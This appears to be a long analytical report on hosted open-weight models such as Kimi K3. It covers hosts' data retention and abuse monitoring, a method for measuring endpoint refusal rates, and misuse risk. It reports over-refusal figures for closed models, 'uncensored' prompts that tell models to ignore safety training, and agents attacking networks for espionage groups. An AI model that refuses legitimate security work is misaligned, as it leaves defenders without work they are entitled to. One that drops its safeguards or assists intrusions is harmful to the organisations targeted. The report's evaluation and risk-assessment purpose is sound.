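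The argument has some force, given that Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model before OpenAI admitted it to trusted access. But it depends on the model being good enough for the work, and Fireworks reports mixed evidence on that. The security company Semgrep found that Kimi K3's ability to find flaws varied widely with the software around it and the size of the codebase, and that it was less precise on the largest one. Trilogy's guide tries to compensate by first using conventional software to map which functions an outside user can reach. The model then examines one small piece of code at a time, and a separate step checks its findings.

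The guide covers more than code review. One of its tools pairs five agents that look for vulnerabilities with agents that try to exploit them, which is close to the work for which Anthropic requires Red Team Access. Trilogy's exercises run against local training applications, and Fireworks says live testing should be authorised. But the published setup requires only a Fireworks key, the address of the application to test and a copy of its code, with no proof that the user owns the application. An attacker who had obtained someone else's code could therefore start the same day, as could the hospital's team.

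Fireworks also presents the service as one that defenders can depend on, but a contract clause quoted by ConductAtlas lets it suspend or close an account with or without notice "for any or no reason". Anthropic has comparable discretion over its programme, so a hospital that switches to a host still faces this risk. Because the weights are public, however, the hospital can keep an account at a second host and move there if the first one cuts it off, which it cannot do with a closed model.

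### Zero data retention and misuse detection

Most of the hosts in the table promise some form of zero data retention. At Fireworks, prompts and answers exist only in the machine's working memory while it processes the request. If the host reuses part of a prompt to save computation, that part can stay in memory for several minutes. On its page for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Fireworks describes this as the default for every customer. OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs on its own service for up to 30 days.

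The lack of logs matters most when someone planning an attack splits the work into harmless-looking questions, spreads them over several accounts, or presents them as routine research. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing safety systems for customers with zero data retention judge each interaction on its own, and that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. Without stored text, nobody can compare those interactions later.

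Hosts deal with the conflict partly through exceptions. DeepInfra promises zero retention but keeps the right to hold records it must retain "to detect, investigate, or respond to" fraud, security incidents or abuse. It is not clear how much text those records might include. DeepInfra's *Data privacy* adds that the company may log a small portion of requests for debugging or security. The contract prevails over the documentation and is narrower on debugging, allowing DeepInfra to keep customer data for support only with the customer's written request or permission. A customer could therefore object to debugging logs it had not authorised, but would have a weaker case against logs kept to investigate abuse.

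A host can still do a good deal without keeping prompts. The table lists the main options, the retention each one needs, and what each would tend to miss.

| Check | What the host must keep | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier on each prompt and answer | Nothing; it can block on the spot | Work split across separate conversations or accounts |
| Counting a customer's classifier results | Categories, confidence scores and times | Whatever the classifier missed, and whether a flag was a mistake |
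| Account, payment and traffic data | Metadata only | The content of the requests |
| Automated review of text in storage the customer controls | Alerts about the type and severity of risk | Context that only a human reader would understand |
| Human review of stored logs | Prompts and answers, often for 30 days | Little in principle, but it comes after the answer |

The first two options need no new technology. An apparently earlier version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes both. AWS may run classifiers, including on models that customers have fine-tuned, to assign each prompt or answer a type of harm and a level of confidence. It then uses those results to look for recurring behaviour, without storing the text. A customer who triggered a malware category 200 times in a week would stand out, even though nobody at AWS could read the requests. But the scores would not show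 whether the customer was a criminal or a hospital recovering from an attack. AWS can ask the customer to explain, so the customer's own records are important.

Chat software usually sends the earlier conversation with each new message, so a classifier can check the whole exchange even if the host hasn't stored it. The classifier doesn't receive those earlier messages if the user starts a new conversation or switches to another account.

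OpenAI addresses that gap with Private Safety Processing, which lets automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. Customers with zero data retention keep the text in storage they control. If the system finds a problem, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the risk but no prompts, and the customer can choose to share more when it appeals. OpenAI was testing this with early customers in August 2026, and its documentation now lists it as an option. The method doesn't require a closed model, so a host of Kimi K3 could build something similar. This would be harder for a small host, which would have to persuade customers to set up the storage.

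Cloud companies already treat open and closed models differently on this point, as Bedrock's current rules show. AWS keeps requests to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days if a classifier flags them, but exempts the open-weight gpt-oss. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days and its staff may review what a classifier flags, although eligible customers are exempt until the end of 2026. Customers therefore get the most privacy with open-weight models, which their developers control least. One reason may be that gpt-oss is less capable than the closed models, so misuse of it matters less, but that reason would be weaker for Kimi K3.

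Zero retention may not be permanent on closed services, either. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw it for particular customers and models, after written notice, if the company considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Even under zero retention, OpenAI always keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child abuse material for manual review.

### Contract bans and working limits

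Suppose a criminal rents an open-weight model from DeepInfra and asks it to write ransomware. The request violates DeepInfra's terms, which forbid illegal uses. The model may refuse because of its training, but DeepInfra's published documents describe no filter that would block the answer if it does not.

The ban matters only if DeepInfra learns of the request, connects it to an account and decides to act. Zero data retention makes DeepInfra less likely to learn of the request. If it does act, it can suspend the service, giving notice where practicable. Ending the contract takes longer because the customer has 30 days after written notice to fix the breach, and by then the criminal already has the ransomware.

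Bedrock does not necessarily block every use it bans. If AWS detects apparent child abuse material in an image, it may block the request immediately, keep the image for review and report it. For other violations, it may email the address on the account to ask how the customer is using the service, and it may suspend a customer who breaks the rules or does not reply. A hospital that uses Bedrock for malware analysis should therefore make sure that somebody reads that mailbox, since it could lose access during an incident if a query goes unanswered.

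Baseten passes much of the enforcement on to its customers. They have to provide guardrails and human oversight, include the weapons clause in their own contracts and enforce it. If they fail and a third party makes a claim, they have to defend Baseten and pay the damages. Baseten can also step in directly if it sees a credible risk of harm to anyone. A company that builds a laboratory assistant on Baseten is responsible for the limits its users face, and a buyer of that assistant would have to read both companies' terms.

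Bans have some effect even without a filter to enforce them. They give a host grounds to close an account quickly when a victim or the police come forward. They also make an established business cautious, because it has a reputation to protect and may have to cover the host's losses. They do little to deter someone who signed up under a false name.

A buyer who wants to know which kind of limit a host has can put a few specific questions to it:

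- Does any program check prompts or answers for this model by default, and does it cover cybersecurity or biology?
- What does a customer see when the program blocks a request, and can a customer switch it off or ask for an exemption?
- What does the host store after a flag, for how long, and who can read it?
- In what circumstances would the host warn, suspend or report a customer?
- Does its agreement with the model's developer require any of these measures?

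A buyer who gets a vague reply to the first question should rely on tests of the endpoint instead. Clear replies are worth adding to the order because, at both Baseten and DeepInfra, a signed order prevails over the general terms on the matters it covers. The host would then be contractually bound to what it described.

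## Testing what a host's endpoint refuses

A buyer can learn what a host intends from its terms, its licences and its replies to questions. The hospital's security team also needs to know how often a particular endpoint, the address where one host serves one model, refuses the team's own requests. A test takes a few thousand requests, and recent measurements of hosted models are a good reason to run one.

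### Why the name and the documents are not enough

Li and colleagues found that hosts selling the same open-weight model mostly charged close to the developer's own price but differed much more in speed and in how much text their endpoints accepted. Services also changed after launch, and several models took less time to begin answering in the last week of the study than in the first week after listing. A host that retunes its servers within weeks could change a filter just as quickly.

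A buyer also cannot easily connect a developer's published safety test to any of these services. To do so, the buyer would need to know the exact version that the provider tested, see an identifier in the API showing which version is responding, and know which changes lead the provider to test again. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reviews the public documentation of 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts) and finds that none documented all three.

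The researchers also probed live services and found that DeepSeek V3 behaved differently across endpoints. Fixed probes repeated over 30 days showed that a service's behaviour can also change over time. The researchers could not tell whether the weights, a hidden prompt or a filter caused these differences, because no provider publicly links what it serves to a tested version. The probes were too limited to measure how common such variation is.

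*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored seven hosts on what they disclose. Only Together AI published the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Hosts often round the weights to save memory (quantization), which can change the answers. The host Replicate labels each deployment with a fingerprint computed from its files and keeps old versions available, so a tester can check later that the files are the same. Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models, filters content by default, but OpenAI's own API does not. A model can also change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek's own API kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

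Routers add more variation. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, asked eight models to label the ideology of sentences from British manifestos. They submitted each sentence 100 times through OpenRouter, which drew on 33 hosts, and set the temperature, which controls the randomness of an answer, to zero. Each sentence should then have received the same label every time, but only 26% to 92% of sentences did, depending on the model. For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within single hosts rather than from switching between them. On the team's own hardware, the labels were perfectly repeatable. Although these results concern ideology labels rather than refusals, whether a model answers a borderline request could vary in the same way.

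Closed models can vary too. *The name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes sending the same 100 harmful requests to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro through two routes. The model complied far more often through one route than the other, even when both reported the same version. The higher compliance rate also fell by about two thirds within twelve days. The post covers one model and one router, so the gap may be unusually large.

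### What outside testers have found

SaferAI, an AI safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks. It refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cybersecurity benchmark on it. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argued that safeguards therefore matter as much as the model's abilities. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and did not answer TechCrunch's questions.

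SaferAI ran its tests through the API of the developer, Z.ai, so the results may not hold at a host such as Fireworks AI. A hospital might welcome a model that refuses nothing, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the July breach.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested the same model without an outside service, by downloading the weights and running them on its own cloud servers. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cybersecurity requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing an exploit step by step. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did and less often than other Chinese models.

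SaferAI's and CAISI's results are compatible if GLM-5.2 reacts mainly to openly malicious wording, as CAISI suspects. It would then refuse many plainly criminal requests but almost no realistic technical tasks. CAISI also warns that results from Z.ai's API or from a third-party host may differ, especially on safeguards.

*CyberDualEval*, by Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), provides more direct evidence about hosts. They built 430 tasks from known vulnerabilities and training challenges, and split each into three requests. The first asks the model to find and explain a flaw, the second asks for a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that someone can trigger the flaw), and the third asks for a working exploit. They sent all 1,290 requests once to each of ten models. Three were open-weight models, reached through OpenRouter with each model fixed to one endpoint.

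| Model | Served by | Refusals out of 1,290 | Where the refusals came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | Third-party endpoint | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Third-party endpoint | 5 | The model |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | Third-party endpoint | 10 | The host's filter |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 865 | OpenAI's filter, except for 2 from the model |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | About 1,070 | Anthropic's filter, except for 5 from the model |

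Across the seven closed models, the provider's filters and fallbacks produced 99.5% of refusals. The most important difference between the closed and hosted models was therefore the filter in front of the model. One of the three third-party endpoints had a visible filter, which stopped fewer than 1% of the requests.

The closed services GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 refused every request for a proof of concept, including 157 that security experts had rated as lower risk. GPT-6 Astra refused only 5 of the 430 requests to find and explain a flaw, while Opus 5.5 refused about half. The figures for hosted models come from one endpoint per model and one attempt per request, and the benchmark does not cover biology.

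GLM 5.3 also shows that a cautious launch may do little to restrict a model later. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai was giving access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. By November, Saebo and colleagues could reach the model through a router, and it refused none of their requests. Other open-weight models are much stricter in some fields, as Kimi K2.6 was with Weidener and colleagues' protein-design requests, so a buyer has to test the specific model and host.

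### Running the test

The procedure below measures refusals and does not try to bypass them. When an endpoint declines a request, the tester records the refusal and moves on without rewording the request.

1. Collect about 200 legitimate requests from the organisation's own work, such as past security tickets or laboratory questions. Keep routine and sensitive requests in roughly the proportions in which staff send them, because the refusal rate applies only to that mix. Ask a colleague to confirm beforehand that each request is legitimate. Remove passwords, patient details and machine names, but keep attached scripts, since a filter may react to them.

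2. Keep the wording that staff would use. On a subset of 50 tasks, Saebo and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 answered 53.4% of the safe requests when they came without any background, but 37.0% when the user mentioned a university lab assignment. A well-meant explanation can therefore change the result.

3. Get the host's written permission and add a published refusal benchmark. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI's terms prohibit "competitive analysis or benchmarking" and that six of nine developers restrict benchmarking directly or through clauses on competing products. Permission also protects the account, because some benchmarks contain openly harmful requests that a host could mistake for misuse. *CyberDualEval* is suitable for security work, while RefusalBench and *BioTIER* (2026) cover biology.

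*aiXamine* (2026) measures over-refusal of everyday requests by combining four benchmarks: XSTest, OR-Bench, OKTest and WildGuard. A higher score means fewer mistaken refusals. Scores can depend heavily on the benchmark. OpenAI's open-weight 120-billion-parameter model scored 92 on XSTest but 15 on OR-Bench.

4. Fix the host, the model version and the settings, and write them down with the date. The settings include the precision, temperature, output limit, system prompt (the standing instructions sent with each request) and any tools the model can use. With a router, name one host and turn off automatic switching. Price does not reveal how faithfully a host runs a model. *Not pinning your OpenRouter provider*, another LessWrong post, found that the most expensive endpoint for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ran at lower precision than a cheaper one. The post also warns that OpenRouter allows data collection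 by default, so change that setting before sending internal requests.

5. Send each request five times, spread over several days. A single attempt can catch a borderline request on either side of the line.

6. Sort every response with the table below, and save the raw response, including its status code and stop reason. Partial answers need their own category, since half of the 18 models that Weidener and colleagues analysed often gave them to dual-use requests.

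| What comes back | How to record it |
|---|---|
| A complete and relevant answer | Answered |
| An answer that omits or blurs the important part | Partial |
| A refusal in the model's own words | Model refusal |
| A policy error or a content-filter stop | Service block |
| An answer from a weaker model | Rerouted |
| Nothing, a cut-off answer or a general error | Failure, to be sent again |

Saebo and colleagues made refusals easier to find by instructing each model to write a fixed marker when, and only when, it declined for safety reasons. A tester who copies this method should use the same instruction on every service. Testers also need to watch agents (models that work through a task in many steps) until the end of the task, because some refuse late. Opus 4.8 used an average of about 247,000 tokens, or fragments of text, before it refused. In 12 cases, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra refused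 after producing a working file.

7. Have people check a sample. They should read every response marked as a refusal and at least 50 marked as answered, ideally without knowing which service wrote them. Automatic sorting can fail badly. *Enmo Safety* (2026) reports that a refusal detector and a language model acting as judge agreed on harmless requests with a kappa of 0.05. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, so at least one of the two methods was almost useless.

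8. Retest on a schedule, for example every month, and after any announced change. *RADE* (2026) recommends a fixed set of requests, to reveal changes, together with a fresh set. It also proposes a simple measure of drift: the share of requests whose outcome differs between two versions.

Drift, the share of requests whose outcome changes between tests, can reveal changes that don't affect the refusal rate. If an endpoint refuses 6 of 200 requests in March and 6 different ones in June, the refusal rate is 3% both times, but 12 outcomes have changed, so drift is 6%. A change is not necessarily a fault, but someone should look at those 12 requests. Drift does not measure whether an answer has become worse while still counting as an answer, so the human check is still necessary.

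Some drift is random variation. In *The name is not the model*, one route accepted 57 of the 100 requests in each of two runs three days apart, but 36 decisions differed between them. The hospital should therefore run the whole set twice in the first week to see how much the outcomes vary when nobody has announced a change.

### A worked example

Suppose the hospital sends its 200 requests to Kimi K3 on one host and to a closed service. The hospital counts a request as refused if at least three of its five attempts end in a model refusal or a service block. The figures below are invented.

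| Service | Requests | Refused | Refusal rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted open-weight model | 200 | 6 | 3% | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| Closed service | 200 | 46 | 23% | 17.7% to 29.3% |

The intervals show how far the true rate for this kind of work could plausibly lie from the observed one, given that another 200 requests would have produced a somewhat different count. They come from a standard formula, the Wilson interval:

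(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of requests and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the hosted model, p = 0.03 and n = 200 give a midpoint of 3.9% and a margin of 2.5 points on either side. The midpoint is above 3% because a rate this close to zero has more room to be higher than lower.

The hospital's sample is 200 requests, although it made 1,000 calls to each service by sending each request five times. Five attempts at the same request tend to have the same outcome, so they add much less information than five different requests. With 30 refusals, treating the 1,000 calls as independent would give an interval of 2.1% to 4.3%, which is too narrow.

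The two intervals are far apart, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Both services received the same requests, so the closed service refused at least 40 that the other did not. The security team should read those requests. The closed service would be a serious obstacle without trusted access if most of them are malware analysis that the team does every week. If most are requests for exploit code that the team rarely needs, the 23% overstates the inconvenience. Neither percentage measures whether the answers were correct.

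The hospital also wants to know whether the host runs its own filter. It sends 50 more requests that a filter might block, and none are blocked, but a filter could still exist. If one blocked 5.8% of such requests, the chance that all 50 would pass is 0.942^50, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test therefore rules out only blocking rates above about 6%. When no requests are blocked, the upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of requests, so the hospital would need about 300 requests without a block to rule out a rate above 1%.

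A real filter can easily have a block rate that low. The filter in front of MiMo V2.6 Pro stopped 10 of 1,290 requests. If a similar filter blocked requests at random at that rate, 50 probes would miss it about two times in three, and the hospital would need about 385 probes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one block. The probes also have to match the filter's subject, because even hundreds of malware questions would not detect a virology filter.

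### How the results can mislead

A tester who leaves a router on its default settings may be measuring several hosts at once. *Not pinning your OpenRouter provider* explains that a larger sample does not solve this because OpenRouter does not choose hosts at random. If a host with a filter handles Monday's requests and one without a filter handles Tuesday's, the model will appear to have become more permissive. Sending every request to the same host removes this problem, but the tester still relies on the router to identify which host answered.

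A single host can cause the same effect by installing a new version, reducing the precision or adding a classifier without announcing it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that even a swapped model is hard to detect, because customers usually see only their requests and the answers. As a reference, testers can run the published model on rented hardware they control. If the endpoint's refusals change while the reference stays the same, the cause is probably on the host's side. Without a reference, an unexplained jump in drift is a reason to discard the old refusal rate and ask the host what changed.

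Empty answers are easy to mistake for refusals. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes rerunning an experiment with DeepSeek R1 on two hosts. Responses from one, Azure, frequently had no final answer, apparently because the model reached its length limit while still reasoning. A script that counted missing answers as refusals would have overstated how often Azure refused. Li and colleagues found that when a request fails, hosts very often return a success code with an empty body or an error message.

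The tester should read the stop reason first, because nothing else distinguishes an empty response of this kind from a block by Anthropic's filters. If it shows that the answer reached the length limit, the tester should raise the limit and resend the request. An empty response with no stop reason counts as a failure, and a host with many failures may be unsuitable for an emergency even if it refuses nothing.

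The tester can also credit a host with limits that the developer trained into the model. Suppose the six refusals in the worked example are all in Kimi K3's own words. A buyer who attributes them to the host might wrongly expect the same protection on all the host's other models. A tester can also mistake the host's limits for the model's, because a host can add hidden instructions to each request that cause refusals that look like the model's own. The model's explanation for a refusal does not settle which of the two caused it. On one of the routes in *The name is not the model*, Gemini justified about one refusal in ten by citing a numbered rule that did not appear in the prompt.

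The hospital can get better evidence by sending the six refused requests, unchanged and with the same settings, to Kimi K3 at a second host or on rented hardware. If the model refuses them there too, its training is the likely cause. If it answers them, the first host has probably added something or runs the model differently, and the hospital can ask that host about those six requests.

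## Judging the misuse risk that hosting adds

An endpoint that answers nearly all of a hospital's requests may also answer an attacker's. A missing filter matters a great deal if the model gives the attacker real help, the attacker couldn't run it without a host, and the host could have noticed or stopped the misuse. It matters little if any of these conditions fails. Cybersecurity and biology differ enough on these points to need separate assessments.

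### What Kimi K3 can do in a cyberattack

In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3 in two ways. The first was ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives a flaw and works towards an exploit in stages, from causing a crash to running arbitrary code. The second, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

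| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to the point of running the attacker's own code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Attempts that completed all 32 steps | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the most capable |

The Decoder reported the American models' ExploitBench average, and the other figures come from the institutes. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in this field a month earlier, scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 on average.

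The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the table compares raw ability. The practical gap is smaller than the table suggests for someone without trusted access, who has to get past those safeguards.

The institutes concluded from the single complete run that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once someone has directed it at a target and given it a way in. Real companies should be harder to attack, because the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path that its designers had deliberately left open. One success in ten attempts is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%, by the Wilson formula from the refusal tests. The institutes could run only selected tests because of the way Kimi K3 was hosted, and their overall rating of its cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone.

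The security company Irregular reached a similar view in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Its testers found that Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from failed approaches more consistently than GLM-5.2. When they had it look for new vulnerabilities, it did relevant work but did not prove a security impact. Its main advantage over earlier open-weight models is thus reliability on long tasks, which an attacker needs to leave an agent running unattended.

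Closed models are also only months ahead of open-weight ones. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If this pattern holds, limits that only closed services apply delay attackers' access to a given level of ability by about half a year.

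Moonshot tried to reduce how much its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, would help attackers. According to The Indian Express, the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the practice environments in which a model learns by trial and error, while retaining general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar unfiltered version.

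Filtering lowered the model's score from 90.5% to 81.0%. But the filtered model still outperformed its predecessor, so an attacker would lose nothing by choosing it instead. Moonshot aimed only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The filtered model's 81.0% can't be compared with Kimi K3's 32% on ExploitBench, because the two tests contain different tasks.

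Other Chinese developers have taken similar steps since their government proposed export controls on AI hacking tools. The journalists Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release and that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing offensive cyber material from training strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness but cannot eliminate the risk. These steps do not affect weights that are already public, including those of Kimi K3.

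### What open-weight models can do in biology

CAISI and UK AISI looked only at Kimi K3's cyber abilities, and there is less evidence on biology. The Next Web reported that the gap of a few months SaferAI found for GLM-5.2 covered biology tasks as well as hacking. Anthropic's limits provide indirect evidence. If the company is right that Opus 5 is too weak at long research tasks to need a biology fallback, the most serious risk starts somewhere above that model's level, but it is unclear whether Kimi K3 is above or below that level.

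Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that the cyber ability of models, "and soon the bio ability", would reach a threshold where they could do harm. Tencent publishes weights, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger.

A model can help with biology by supplying knowledge the user lacks or by doing long analytical work on material the user already has, and these call for different safeguards. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer on AI and biosecurity, points out that refusal training deals with neither, because the knowledge stays in the weights after someone removes the refusals.

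Filtering the training data works better against the first kind of help. The Counterfactual describes an experiment called Deep Ignorance, in which researchers removed documents about biological risks before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models scored close to random guessing on questions about dangerous biology and kept their general abilities. Even after the researchers trained them further on 300 million tokens of the missing material, the models scored well below unfiltered ones.

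But a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied with a request, for example through a search tool. No defence the researchers tested withstood further training combined with supplied documents. The experiment used models about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3, and a larger model might infer more of what the filter removed.

The same filtered weights can therefore carry different risks depending on what the host connects to them. A model that answers from memory alone would be of little use to someone seeking virology information it lacks, but with web search it could find that information and help interpret it. The filtering Moonshot announced for Kimi K3.1 Pro concerned cyber data, so it gives a host no reason to expect that model to contain less biological knowledge.

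### Who could run the model without a host

The published files of Kimi K3 take up 1,560.86 GB, according to the accelerator maker AMD (2026). For normal use, the weights have to fit in the accelerators' own memory. A common type of server has eight accelerators, so whether one server is enough depends on how much memory each accelerator has.

| Server with eight accelerators | Total memory | Weights on each accelerator | Can it hold Kimi K3? |
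|---|---|---|---|
| 192 GB each, such as Nvidia's B200 | 1,536 GB | About 205 GB needed, 192 GB available | No |
| 288 GB each, such as Nvidia's B300 or AMD's MI355X | 2,304 GB | About 205 GB needed, 288 GB available | Yes |

Spheron, a company that rents out accelerators, calculates that the smaller server is about 25 GB short. The real shortfall is larger, because software that splits the model across eight accelerators has to copy some parts onto all of them. AMD went through the files piece by piece and found that the model takes up 205 GB per accelerator, or about 1,640 GB in total. This leaves more than 80 GB free on each accelerator in the larger server. A single conversation at the model's maximum length of a million tokens needs about 15 GB of that.

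The larger server can hold the model but could not serve many people at once. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a widely used inference engine, warns that the model "can barely fit" on one such machine and requires at least 16 of the smaller accelerators. Moonshot's recommendation of 64 or more is presumably meant for a busy service. An attacker who needs the model for one campaign can run it on far less hardware.

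Even the minimum hardware needed to run the model is out of reach for most individuals. Featherless, a company that hosts models, estimates that the hardware costs $740,000. It also says the smallest published compressed copy of the model is 466 GB, while the largest consumer graphics cards have 32 GB of memory. Featherless benefits if owning hardware looks expensive, because it sells the alternative, but the memory figures are hard to dispute.

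A host charges customers for the model by how much they use it. Fortune (2026) reports a price of $15 per million output tokens (the text the model writes) for Kimi K3. At that rate, $740,000 would pay for about 49 billion output tokens. A criminal who could never buy the server can therefore start with a few dollars. In this sense, hosting opens the largest open-weight models to people who could not otherwise use them.

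Customers can also rent hardware and install the model themselves. Spheron, for example, publishes instructions for running Kimi K3 on rented accelerators that the customer controls. The company that owns the machine supplies no chat service that could refuse a request. Renting takes technical skill and costs far more per hour than a few API calls, so the people who depend on a host to run the model for them are those short of money or expertise, not well-funded criminal groups or states.

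Small models can run without a host. A model with 14 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, takes up about 7 GB and runs on an ordinary graphics card. A host's limits don't affect someone for whom such a model is good enough.

### Misuse that investigators have observed

In late October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike described the largest reported case so far of attackers directing AI agents that used an open-weight model. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), an espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days, including foreign ministries, telecoms providers and American semiconductor companies. A human operator gave instructions in Chinese, and the agents planned and carried out the work, mostly with a DeepSeek model and partly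 with a commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside the networks of nine organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports a wider count of about 140 compromised targets, which CrowdStrike gave to the news site CyberScoop. That count includes cases in which CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that a human typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while the agents could exceed 1,500. Their techniques were mostly familiar, so the group gained speed and breadth more than new abilities. The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike's conclusion that such tools let small teams "quickly scale intrusions across many targets simultaneously".

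It is unclear from this coverage where the DeepSeek model was running. If the group bought access from DeepSeek or from a host, that company processed the traffic and could have acted on it, but no outside company could have refused the group's requests if it ran the weights itself. Help Net Security also covers a smaller campaign, reported by the security company Kaspersky, against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. In that campaign, the model ran on the attackers' own control server, so a host's filter could not have checked the requests unless the server passed them to an outside service.

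The Taiwanese research company TeamT5 had already looked at why attackers choose DeepSeek. State-affiliated Chinese groups more than doubled their attacks after they began to delegate routine work to AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, attributed DeepSeek's popularity to its power and its "very low cyber guardrails". He said Western models are highly sought-after but take much more effort because of their stricter limits. TeamT5 had seen no incident with Kimi K3, which its researchers believed was too expensive for hackers to run. But they said this only weeks after Moonshot published the weights, and customers of a host do not pay to run the whole model.

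Some attackers have used closed models despite their strict limits. The security company TeamT5 found that one group used Anthropic's Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems. CyCraft, another security company, found that a seller of hacking software had consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank.

#### Exposed self-run servers

Some people who run models themselves leave them open to anyone on the internet. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machine, accepts requests only from the same computer unless the owner changes a setting. SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys, a company that scans the internet, to count Ollama servers. Its report *Silent Brothers* identifies 175,108 servers in 130 countries that accepted requests from the internet during 293 days of scanning.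 About 23,000 of them accounted for most of the activity, and 36% of the servers appeared only once.

An outsider can use such a server for free and without an account. The owner pays for the electricity, and no company monitors the requests. SentinelLABS considers this an advantage for spam, phishing and disinformation, which need large volumes of text. Almost half of the servers also advertised that their models could use tools to run code or call other programs, which makes it more dangerous to leave them open.

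The models on these servers are mostly small. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, at least 200 times smaller than Kimi K3. At least 201 servers had standard "uncensored" instructions that tell the model to ignore its safety training. The researchers could read the system prompts of roughly a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harm, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. That comes to just under 2% of all the models they observed. The researchers saw how owners had set up their machines but not what strangers asked the models to do, so the study shows how much free capacity attackers could use but not how much of it they do use.

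#### Uncensored derivatives

Many models without refusals are available. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified more than 11,000 uncensored derivatives on Hugging Face, starting from a small set of known examples and tracing how models descend from one another and which datasets they share. CBS News counted more than 8,000 by searching model names, which misses models whose names give no hint, so the true number today is probably higher than either figure. Criminals increasingly use such models behind the malicious services they sell, according to the same paper.

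Hugging Face's content policy, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, restricts content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code" and allows immediate action against clear violations. The policy can be read as covering models built for malware but not general-purpose uncensored models, which generate nothing until they receive a request and can write crime fiction or help a security team as well as write malware. Thousands of uncensored models are still on the site, which suggests that Hugging Face applies the policy narrowly or seldom.

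A copy of Kimi K3 with its refusals removed needs the same hardware as the original, so it doesn't help someone who lacks that hardware unless a host will serve it. If the host accepts customers' own weights, as Fireworks does, the host's filter is the only technical limit left.

### Whether host limits reduce misuse or move it

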